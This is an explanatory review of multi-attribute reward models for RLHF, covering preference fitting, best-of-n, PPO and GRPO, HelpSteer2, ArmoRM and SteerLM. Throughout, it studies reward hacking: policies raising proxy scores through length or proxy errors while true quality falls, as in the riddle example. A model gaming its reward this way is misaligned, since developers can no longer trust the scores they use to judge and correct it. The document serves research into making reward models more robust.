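# Multi-attribute reward models and their robustness when a policy is trained on them

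## How reward models are trained, and how optimising against them goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to represent how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in training because people cannot grade every response a model produces during training. Most reward models return one score per response, but a multi-attribute reward model returns several, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which a rule then combines into the single score that training needs. Both kinds only approximate human judgement, and training a language model hard against either tends to produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

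The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT.

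### Fitting the reward model

The judgements are usually comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs in which one response ranks above the other. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. The developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small output layer, called a head, that returns one number.

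To get from pairs to scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace back to the ranking of sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

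The training loss for a pair is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeller's stated preference (all logarithms here are natural). Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.73. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. This effect is strongest for pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the labeller.

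Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang's team shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not even get the differences right, since any function that orders the responses correctly will pick the same best one. This holds when the reward model only has to choose among finished responses, but not when an algorithm averages scores, because a single very high score can then outweigh several modest ones. Multi-attribute models mostly get their attribute scores from attribute regression instead, in which the network learns to reproduce annotators' numerical ratings.

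To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained the models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Still, a policy trained on such a model is optimised for a score that mispredicts roughly three comparisons in ten.

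### Three ways of applying pressure

Researchers mostly measure how hard a policy has been optimised against a reward model using KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For each response the optimised policy produces, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over many responses, in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical.

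The simplest method leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses to a prompt and the reward model's favourite is kept. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it has a short derivation. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives the formula. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, sampled up to n = 405. There log n is 6.00 and (n − 1)/n is 0.998, so the divergence is about 5 nats. Each further nat is expensive: going from 4 nats to 5 means going from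 about 148 samples to 405.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, which gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with n. The error is small when every response is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain a repeat. This is usually true of answers several sentences long, but usually not of answers that consist of a single word or number.

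PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value model, predicts what score to expect. The gap between outcome and expectation is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one update. Since nothing in this prevents the policy from drifting a long way over many updates, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

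R = r − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

On average, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training recipes, used β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise and so needs a weaker penalty. At β = 0.05, a 200-token response loses about one point of reward if each token is about 10% more likely than it was at the start of training.

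*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy, and instead estimates the expected score from other responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of responses (64 in the original work), and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 would give the same advantages. So when the responses in a group are nearly equal in quality, GRPO enlarges small differences in their scores that may well be noise.

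The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same prompt. The original version of GRPO keeps a KL penalty but puts it in the loss instead of the reward. Some later work omits the penalty. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains a model on mathematics without it, using rewards from a rule-based checker. Such a checker leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does, so this result is weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward comes from a learned model.

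### When the score rises and quality does not

Reward hacking is raising the optimised score while the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which the reward model scored at 0.23. With a hundred samples, it returned a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, which scored 0.90.

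Studying this systematically requires a second judgement of each response, and collecting enough human judgements to fit curves is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method that most later work on the subject uses, in which a large reward model replaces the humans. They used this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The optimisation doesn't use the gold score, so if the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

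Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curves fit two simple formulas:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how steep the early gain is, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down (this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 samples, and the gain is gone by 16 nats. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it still fit.

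*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more gently. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. A member of the team said in a LessWrong thread on the paper that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did, and the paper warns against using it to compare different optimisation methods. A fair test of two reward models therefore has to use the same method for both.

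Raising the KL penalty made PPO stop at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues say this result could be sensitive to their settings, so it does not prove that penalties are useless. It does suggest looking for improvement in the reward model itself.

Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that the gold score falls, rather than just flattening, because optimisation takes the policy into regions where the proxy has no training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after length had stopped helping. They expect errors like this to account for most of β, though they ran no experiment that separates them from other kinds. Independent, normally distributed noise in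 the proxy would shrink the gain in gold score but would not make the score fall. If the gold score were also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, a response two points above average on the proxy would be one point above average in gold, on average, and a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average.

These results come from a synthetic setting, which by design does not capture any gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. The riddle illustrates that gap. At 30,000 samples, best-of-n returned an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the sponge answer.

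Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and found that the PPO formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall. The most recent repeat of the design, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. It found that the height of the gold peak grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost as well, but growth is very slow under either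 law. Under the square-root law, raising the peak by 40% requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The trend held even when label noise reversed a third of the comparisons. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for a policy trained by PPO or GRPO.

If more comparisons help so little, collecting a different kind of judgement may help more, which is part of the appeal of attribute ratings. Developers often compare reward models on benchmarks, without training any policy. RewardBench presents a prompt with a better and a worse response, in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. RM-Bench does the same with responses that differ by subtle errors, and varies their style so that a reward model scores lower if it favours long or heavily formatted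 text over correct text. Both benchmarks measure how a reward model ranks fixed responses, and researchers disagree about how much this accuracy, or even a gold score, tells us about a trained policy.

In the best-of-n formula, a better reward model could raise α, lower β or do both. Either change moves the gold score's peak outwards, but the score stops falling altogether only if β drops to zero. Zhang and colleagues claim that attribute scores help against reward hacking even on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Does scoring several attributes delay the fall in the gold score, prevent it, or do neither?

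## How attribute ratings are collected and turned into a reward

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the annotators of *HelpSteer2*, a dataset for NVIDIA, an example that shows what attribute ratings add to a preference. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both are correct, but most people would probably prefer the first because the user asked for a yes or a no. A preference dataset would record that choice without the reason for it. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, both responses get full marks for correctness, but the second loses a point for helpfulness and is separately rated as wordier.

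### Ratings from people

NVIDIA built HelpSteer, its first dataset of this kind, to address a weakness of preference data. If the data doesn't record why people preferred a response, a reward model can learn to reward anything that preferred responses have in common. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) were mainly worried that reward models trained on preferences alone would favour length for its own sake, so they asked people about wordiness separately from quality.

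They also wanted to address problems with an earlier dataset, Open Assistant, in which volunteers rated responses for quality, creativity and humour. Models that NVIDIA trained on it still made factual errors, padded their answers and did poorly on tasks such as summarising a supplied text.

HelpSteer contains 37,120 rated responses to about 10,000 prompts. Contractors for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the prompts, and templates generated the rest. A 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

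- Helpfulness: how useful the response is overall.
- Correctness: whether it is factually right and covers everything the prompt asked for.
- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: how much education a reader needs to follow the language.
- Verbosity: how wordy it is, given what the prompt called for.

Only the first three attributes measure quality. A complexity rating of 4 means an expert could have written the response, which suits some readers but not others.

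Each HelpSteer response has ratings from one annotator, who judged it independently of the other responses to the same prompt. The team chose independent ratings because the work grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows roughly quadratically.

HelpSteer2 put more effort into annotation because early tests suggested that noisy ratings were limiting the reward model's performance. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would also get a much higher score. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than two points on helpfulness for either response. About half of the annotations went unused. The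 final dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. This filtering made the ratings more consistent but also removed some prompts on which people reasonably disagree.

Most of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources, which included three generations of NVIDIA models, the open model Mixtral and, for about 6% of responses, human writers. The team removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators could not be expected to judge them. A developer who trains a policy on programming questions against a HelpSteer2 reward model is therefore working outside the reward model's attribute data.

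The guidelines define every point on every scale. On correctness, a response scores 4 if it is "completely correct and accurate to what is requested by the prompt", with no necessary detail missing. An accurate answer that omits necessary detail therefore scores below 4. A response scores 2 if it contains "a mix of correct and incorrect information" but still roughly does what the prompt asks.

Verbosity is rated relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. A long response gets a 4 whether its length comes from useful detail or repetition, so the rating doesn't measure padding.

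### Ratings from a language model

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. This produced 255,864 responses, about twelve times as many as in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, where honesty means admitting uncertainty when the model does not know.

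For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated all four responses to an instruction in one prompt, using written criteria for each score, and had to give a rationale for its ratings. The responses came from a pool that included models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers and a reward model would not treat that style as a sign of quality. However, UltraFeedback has no verbosity rating, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as raters can be biased towards certain response lengths.

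The HelpSteer team found it hard to trust GPT-4's ratings without human checks, and they pointed out that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Cui and colleagues did compare GPT-4 with three student annotators on 400 pairs of responses, and found that it agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. But the students only said which response was better overall, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4 can tell, say, truthfulness from helpfulness.

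### Predicting the ratings

A multi-attribute reward model has the same structure as a single-score one, except that its linear head has one output per attribute. The head works on the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the language model computes as it reads a text. If h is the hidden state at the end of the response, the score for attribute k is

s_k = w_k · h

The head has a separate list of weights, w_k, for each attribute. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. If r_k is the annotators' rating, the loss for one response is the sum of the squared errors:

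L = Σ_k (s_k − r_k)²

The table applies this to the two answers about the song. The ratings are those in the HelpSteer2 guidelines, and the predictions are invented.

| Attribute | Rating of "No" | Rating of the full sentence | Prediction for the full sentence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
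| Complexity | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

The loss is 0.74. The next training step will raise the predictions for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and lower the other two. If the developers are training the language model as well as the head, all five errors also change the hidden state that the five scores share. Information that helps predict verbosity therefore ends up in the hidden state even if verbosity has no weight in the final reward. Bradley–Terry training on the same two answers would use only the fact that people preferred the first.

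Converting ratings into preferences also discards how far apart the ratings were. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly.

One further advantage HelpSteer2 claims for attribute regression is that scores mean the same thing for every prompt. Bradley–Terry training allows scores to shift by a different constant for each prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. With ratings as targets, a 4 should always be better than a 2. This can help when an algorithm compares scores across prompts, but best-of-n and GRPO only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant has no effect.

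Nothing in the loss guarantees the other claim, that a model that predicts verbosity separately can tell wordiness from quality. If annotators overrated the helpfulness of long responses, the model will learn to overrate it too, however accurately it predicts verbosity. When Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, they found that most of its attribute scores were highly correlated with its verbosity score, so they had to add a correction.

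### Combining the scores: a plain mean

Policy training needs one number per response. Averaging the attributes is the simplest way to get one, but it is a mistake for the ratings in the table because it favours the response that was rated less helpful. The full sentence averages 2.8 and "No" averages 2.4, because higher ratings for complexity and verbosity raise the mean just as higher ratings for helpfulness do.

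UltraFeedback is better suited to averaging, since a higher rating is better on all four of its attributes. Cui and colleagues averaged each response's ratings, used the averages to decide which of two responses was better, and then trained their reward model, UltraRM, on those comparisons. UltraRM therefore gives a single score, although its training data started out as attribute ratings.

Cui and colleagues also trained a version on GPT-4's overall score for each response instead of the average of its attribute ratings, with the same additional preference data. Across four sets of human preferences, the version trained on averaged attributes was right 71.0% of the time and the other 69.9%, and most of the gap came from one set. GPT-4 had rated attributes for four responses at a time but had given overall scores one response at a time. As they acknowledge, the small advantage may therefore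 come from rating the responses together.

### Combining the scores: fixed weights

The HelpSteer2 team published a weight for each attribute. For their reward model based on Llama 3 70B, the final score is

R = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence + 0.55 · complexity − 0.4 · verbosity

With the ratings from the table, "No" scores 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 0 − 0 = 7.6 and the full sentence scores 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 0.55 − 0.8 = 6.7, which is the right order. The weights for the larger model, based on Nemotron-4 340B, are 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. Correctness again has the largest weight, and verbosity has a negative one.

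Because verbosity has a negative weight, if two responses have the same scores on the other four attributes, the less wordy one gets the higher reward. One reason this could help is that the quality scores may be slightly too high for long responses, and subtracting some of the verbosity score would correct for that. A longer response can still earn a higher reward, because complexity has a positive weight. A response that goes up by one point on both complexity and verbosity gains 0.15.

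The team searched for weights that would separate better from worse responses on RewardBench. The signs and sizes of the weights therefore reflect which responses that benchmark labels as better, and the benchmark slightly overestimates the model's accuracy. Five weights can't overfit nearly 3,000 test pairs by much, but not all of the models it was compared with were tuned on RewardBench.

For policy training, NVIDIA used a shorter formula, called the goodness score, which keeps only the first three terms and so has no explicit penalty for verbosity. For PPO, the team subtracted the average goodness score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. Under the shorter formula, the full sentence scores 6.95 and "No" still scores 7.6, but the difference now comes entirely from the helpfulness score.

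Any fixed set of weights has a mathematical consequence that matters for robustness. If a_k is the weight on attribute k, then

R = Σ_k a_k (w_k · h) = (Σ_k a_k w_k) · h

The expression in the last pair of brackets is one list of weights, so a single output can replace the five and give exactly the same reward. The attribute ratings still influenced the hidden state and determined the combined weights. But during policy optimisation, the model is a single-score reward model, so a response needs only a high weighted sum and does not have to do well on each of the five attributes.

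### Combining the scores: a gate

Fixed weights give each attribute the same importance on every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. Suppose that a detailed answer to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. With equal weights, both get a reward of 0.55. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the refusal gets 0.73 and the detailed answer gets 0.41.

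ArmoRM chooses its weights with a gating network. It has 19 attributes from eight datasets:

- the five HelpSteer attributes
- five from UltraFeedback, including its overall score
- five from a dataset of rated code, such as readability and style
- one each from four other datasets, including a label for whether a response is safe

The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss skips missing ratings. They kept attributes with similar names separate because the raters and criteria differed between datasets. For example, people rated helpfulness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback.

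They took a Llama 3 8B reward model that several of them had helped train on preferences, froze it, and fitted only the linear head. This takes so little compute that an ordinary regression package can do it on a CPU.

The next step is the correction for length. From each attribute score, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score:

s′_k = s_k − λ_k · s_verbosity

The team chose each λ_k so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses. With ordinary linear correlation, λ_k would be the slope of a line fitted to attribute k against verbosity, so if correctness scores rose by 0.3 on average for each extra point of verbosity, λ would be 0.3. ArmoRM uses rank correlation, so its exact values differ. The correction has to come before the gate because the gate's weights cannot be negative, so the gate cannot subtract verbosity as the HelpSteer2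 weights do.

The correlation with length is zero on average across UltraFeedback responses, none of which were optimised against ArmoRM. A policy trained on ArmoRM produces different responses, and the correlation could return in those.

The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected attribute scores. To train the gate, the team froze everything else and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to roughly a million preference pairs from ten datasets. They multiplied the score by a learned factor that starts at 100, because scores between 0 and 1 differ too little to represent a strong preference. With a factor of 100, a difference of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer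 the higher-scoring response.

ArmoRM learns attribute scores from ratings and the attributes' relative importance from preferences, in two separate stages. SMORM, by Zhang and colleagues, trains on both kinds of data at once.

The gate makes the model harder to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, treats ArmoRM as a stress test because the combined weights change from prompt to prompt. For some analyses it instead uses the average of the 19 attributes' weights, which is only an approximation. The gate can make the reward better suited to a prompt, but all responses to that prompt share the same combined weights. The argument about fixed weights therefore applies here too, and the reward does not become several separate tests.

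Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue for the design mainly because people can inspect it. If 60% of a score came from length, a developer could see this and change the weights. This is an advantage over a single score, provided each attribute score measures what its name suggests.

### SteerLM: asking for attribute values

A weighted sum can only treat an attribute as something to increase or decrease. It cannot express a preference for medium length. SteerLM, a method that NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, can, because it skips the sum and tells the policy which attribute values to aim for. *HelpSteer* describes four steps:

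1. Train a model to predict attribute ratings.
2. Use it to label a large collection of existing prompts and responses.
3. Fine-tune a language model on this collection with the labels included in the input, so that it learns what a response with those values looks like.
4. Optionally, sample new responses from the result, label them and train again.

The labels are plain text. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which trains a SteerLM-style model as a baseline, puts a list of attributes and levels before the question. Users of the finished policy can then choose the levels. The HelpSteer team set all five of their attributes to 4. HelpSteer2's responses are about three times as long as HelpSteer's, so a verbosity of 4 meant a much wordier response, and the team got better results by setting both verbosity and complexity to 2.

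For HelpSteer, the team replaced the original attribute predictor, a language model, with the linear heads described above. They also dropped the fourth step because it helped little. The resulting method uses no reinforcement learning. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes the original method as one large round of supervised training on existing responses. A policy trained this way has little opportunity to find the predictor's mistakes, although it will learn from any responses that the predictor labelled wrongly.

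HelpSteer tested the method on Llama 2 70B with MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The SteerLM model scored 7.54, and a model trained on the same responses without attribute labels scored 6.29. The SteerLM model's answers were also almost twice as long, at 1,193 characters on average against 604, which may have raised its score from GPT-4. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Meta's Llama 2 chat model wrote even longer answers and scored only 6.86. In a blind test, 12 volunteers preferred the SteerLM model to Meta's chat model in 57.5% of comparisons.

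Removing any one of the five attributes from the labels lowered the MT Bench score, to between 6.92 and 7.17, and removing correctness lowered it most. Removing helpfulness slightly raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575. The team take this as a sign that optimising for helpfulness alone can make answers somewhat less correct, though a difference this small in a single experiment is weak evidence.

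The policy follows the requested values more closely for some attributes than for others. Turning verbosity up raised the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning complexity up raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Since the original method does not enforce the requested values, the HelpSteer2 team developed a second version, SteerLM 2.0. With x for the prompt, y for a response and a for the requested attribute values, its target comes from Bayes' rule:

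P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The first factor is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response has the requested attribute values. A linear head outputs a single number rather than a probability, so the team turned each prediction into a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve around that number. For a predicted rating of 3.2, the curve has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The second factor is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the response.

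Training then samples ten responses to each prompt from the policy and weights each one by how probable it is under the target compared with the policy that generated it. This makes the policy more likely to produce the heavily weighted responses. The team ran this procedure twice.

SteerLM 2.0 is more exposed to reward hacking than the original because the reward model scores the policy's own responses and the policy moves towards those that score well. But two factors in the formula limit this risk. P(y | x) keeps the policy close to ordinary text, much as a KL penalty does, and P(a | x, y) can never exceed 1, so an extreme attribute score cannot give a response unlimited weight.

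The original method did poorly in at least one test outside NVIDIA. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reimplemented SteerLM, with some changes, for a dialogue task. The policy moved far from its starting point and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. Because of the changes, this result doesn't show that NVIDIA's version has the same problem.

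### The leaderboards of 2024

Multi-attribute reward models did very well on RewardBench in the middle of 2024. These are selected results from 12 June of that year, as the HelpSteer2 team reported them:

| Reward model | How it scores responses | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B with HelpSteer2 | Attributes, fixed weights | 92.0% |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | Attributes, gate | 90.8% |
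| Llama 3 70B with HelpSteer2 | Attributes, fixed weights | 88.8% |
| RLHFlow (Llama 3 8B) | Compares two responses directly | 87.1% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | Prompted to act as a judge | 85.9% |

This ranking is dated and does not show which kind of reward model leads in 2026. ArmoRM and SteerLM still appear in 2026 research, but *reward-lens* uses ArmoRM as a test case and *Steerable by Design* uses SteerLM as a baseline, and neither role implies that they are still the best.

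The 2024 results also do not show that the attributes caused the high scores. The HelpSteer2 paper compares reward models trained from the same Llama 3 70B model on different datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, but the one trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes, scored only 66.1%. That was worse than the 73.9% from training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of plain preference comparisons. HelpSteer2 had more annotators per response, heavier filtering and responses from stronger models than the original, and these changes evidently mattered a great deal.

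ArmoRM allows a closer comparison, because its language model is a frozen copy of an existing single-score reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report overall scores of 83.6% for the original and 89.0% for ArmoRM, counting some older test sets. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on the harder chat questions, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easy chat questions. Since the hidden states were identical, the improvement must come from how ArmoRM turns them into a score. However, its gate was also trained on about a million preference pairs, including 80,000 on step-by-step mathematics. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not train a single-score head on the same pairs, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the attributes and how much from the extra data.

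## The view that several attributes make a poor response harder to score highly

Supporters of multi-attribute reward models also argue that scoring several qualities separately makes it harder for a policy in training to get a high score for a poor response.

According to this view, a single score doesn't show why a response was rated highly. If the reward model has learned to reward length, a developer watching the training sees the reward go up but can't tell whether the answers have become more correct or just longer. With separate scores for correctness, coherence and verbosity, padding should raise only the verbosity score. The developer can then give verbosity a weight of zero, or a negative one, so that padding no longer raises the overall reward.

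Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that several attributes force the policy to improve on all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that three attribute scores each overrate a certain kind of bad answer 20% of the time, independently. All three would then overrate the same answer only 0.8% of the time, so a policy that had to satisfy all three would have far fewer mistakes to exploit. Much of this protection disappears if the scores tend to make the same mistakes or if the aggregation doesn't require a good result on every attribute.

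Attribute scores may also be more accurate to begin with, because narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same group of workers judge answers to factual questions both by marking specific errors and by choosing the better of two answers. The workers agreed with one another more often about the errors. A reward model for missing information ranked 70.9% of its test pairs correctly, while a reward model for overall preference ranked 57.2% of its own correctly. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question.

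### A gold score under growing pressure

Most of the early evidence for this view comes from four experiments, only one of which tracked a gold score while increasing the optimisation pressure. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. They had an existing language model answer each question with a number from 1 to 10, and added the response's length as a 14th feature. The final score is a weighted sum of these features. Go and colleagues fitted the 14 weights to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the method trains only those weights and needs no attribute ratings from people.

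They argue that a model with so few trainable weights has little room to pick up accidental patterns in the preference data. To check this, they trained two copies on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, used one copy to choose the best of n responses, and compared both copies' scores for the chosen responses. Their scores stayed much closer together than those of two single-score models trained on the same data. This shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate, since both copies would share any mistakes in the language model's answers.

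Go and colleagues' overoptimisation test follows the design of Gao and colleagues. They used two public reward models as gold models, one for each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP consists of replies to forum posts. A small policy with 780 million parameters wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. For each n, they averaged the proxy and gold scores of the selected responses, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across the values of n. A correlation of 1 means that the average gold score rose whenever the average proxy score did.

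| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 features, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Single score, trained from Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The fair comparison is between the two Flan-T5 models, because both start from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The GPT-3.5 version had an easier test because it was tested only up to n = 16, about 1.8 nats of KL divergence, compared with 4.5 nats for the others.

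With Flan-T5, the 14 features clearly did better than a single score. On SHP, the single-score model's gold score had almost no relation to its proxy score, while the 14-feature model's gold score mostly rose with its proxy score. The gap between proxy and gold still widened as n grew, so the features delayed overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Rank correlation also ignores the size of changes, so a gold score that rose steadily by tiny amounts would still give a correlation near 1.

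It is less clear that using several attributes caused the improvement. Go and colleagues also had another language model, Claude 2, compare the response that each reward model scored highest out of 16 with a randomly chosen one. On HH-RLHF, Claude preferred the highest-scoring response 58.8% of the time with the single-score model and 74.2% with the 14-feature model. With only the helpfulness question, the figure was 70.7%. Asking a language model one broad question therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain, and the remaining 3.5 percentage points are about the size of the standard error. Go and colleagues suggest that the preference data may have been too small to train a good single-score model. They did not repeat the gold-score test with helpfulness alone, so the robustness may also come mainly from the prompted language model.

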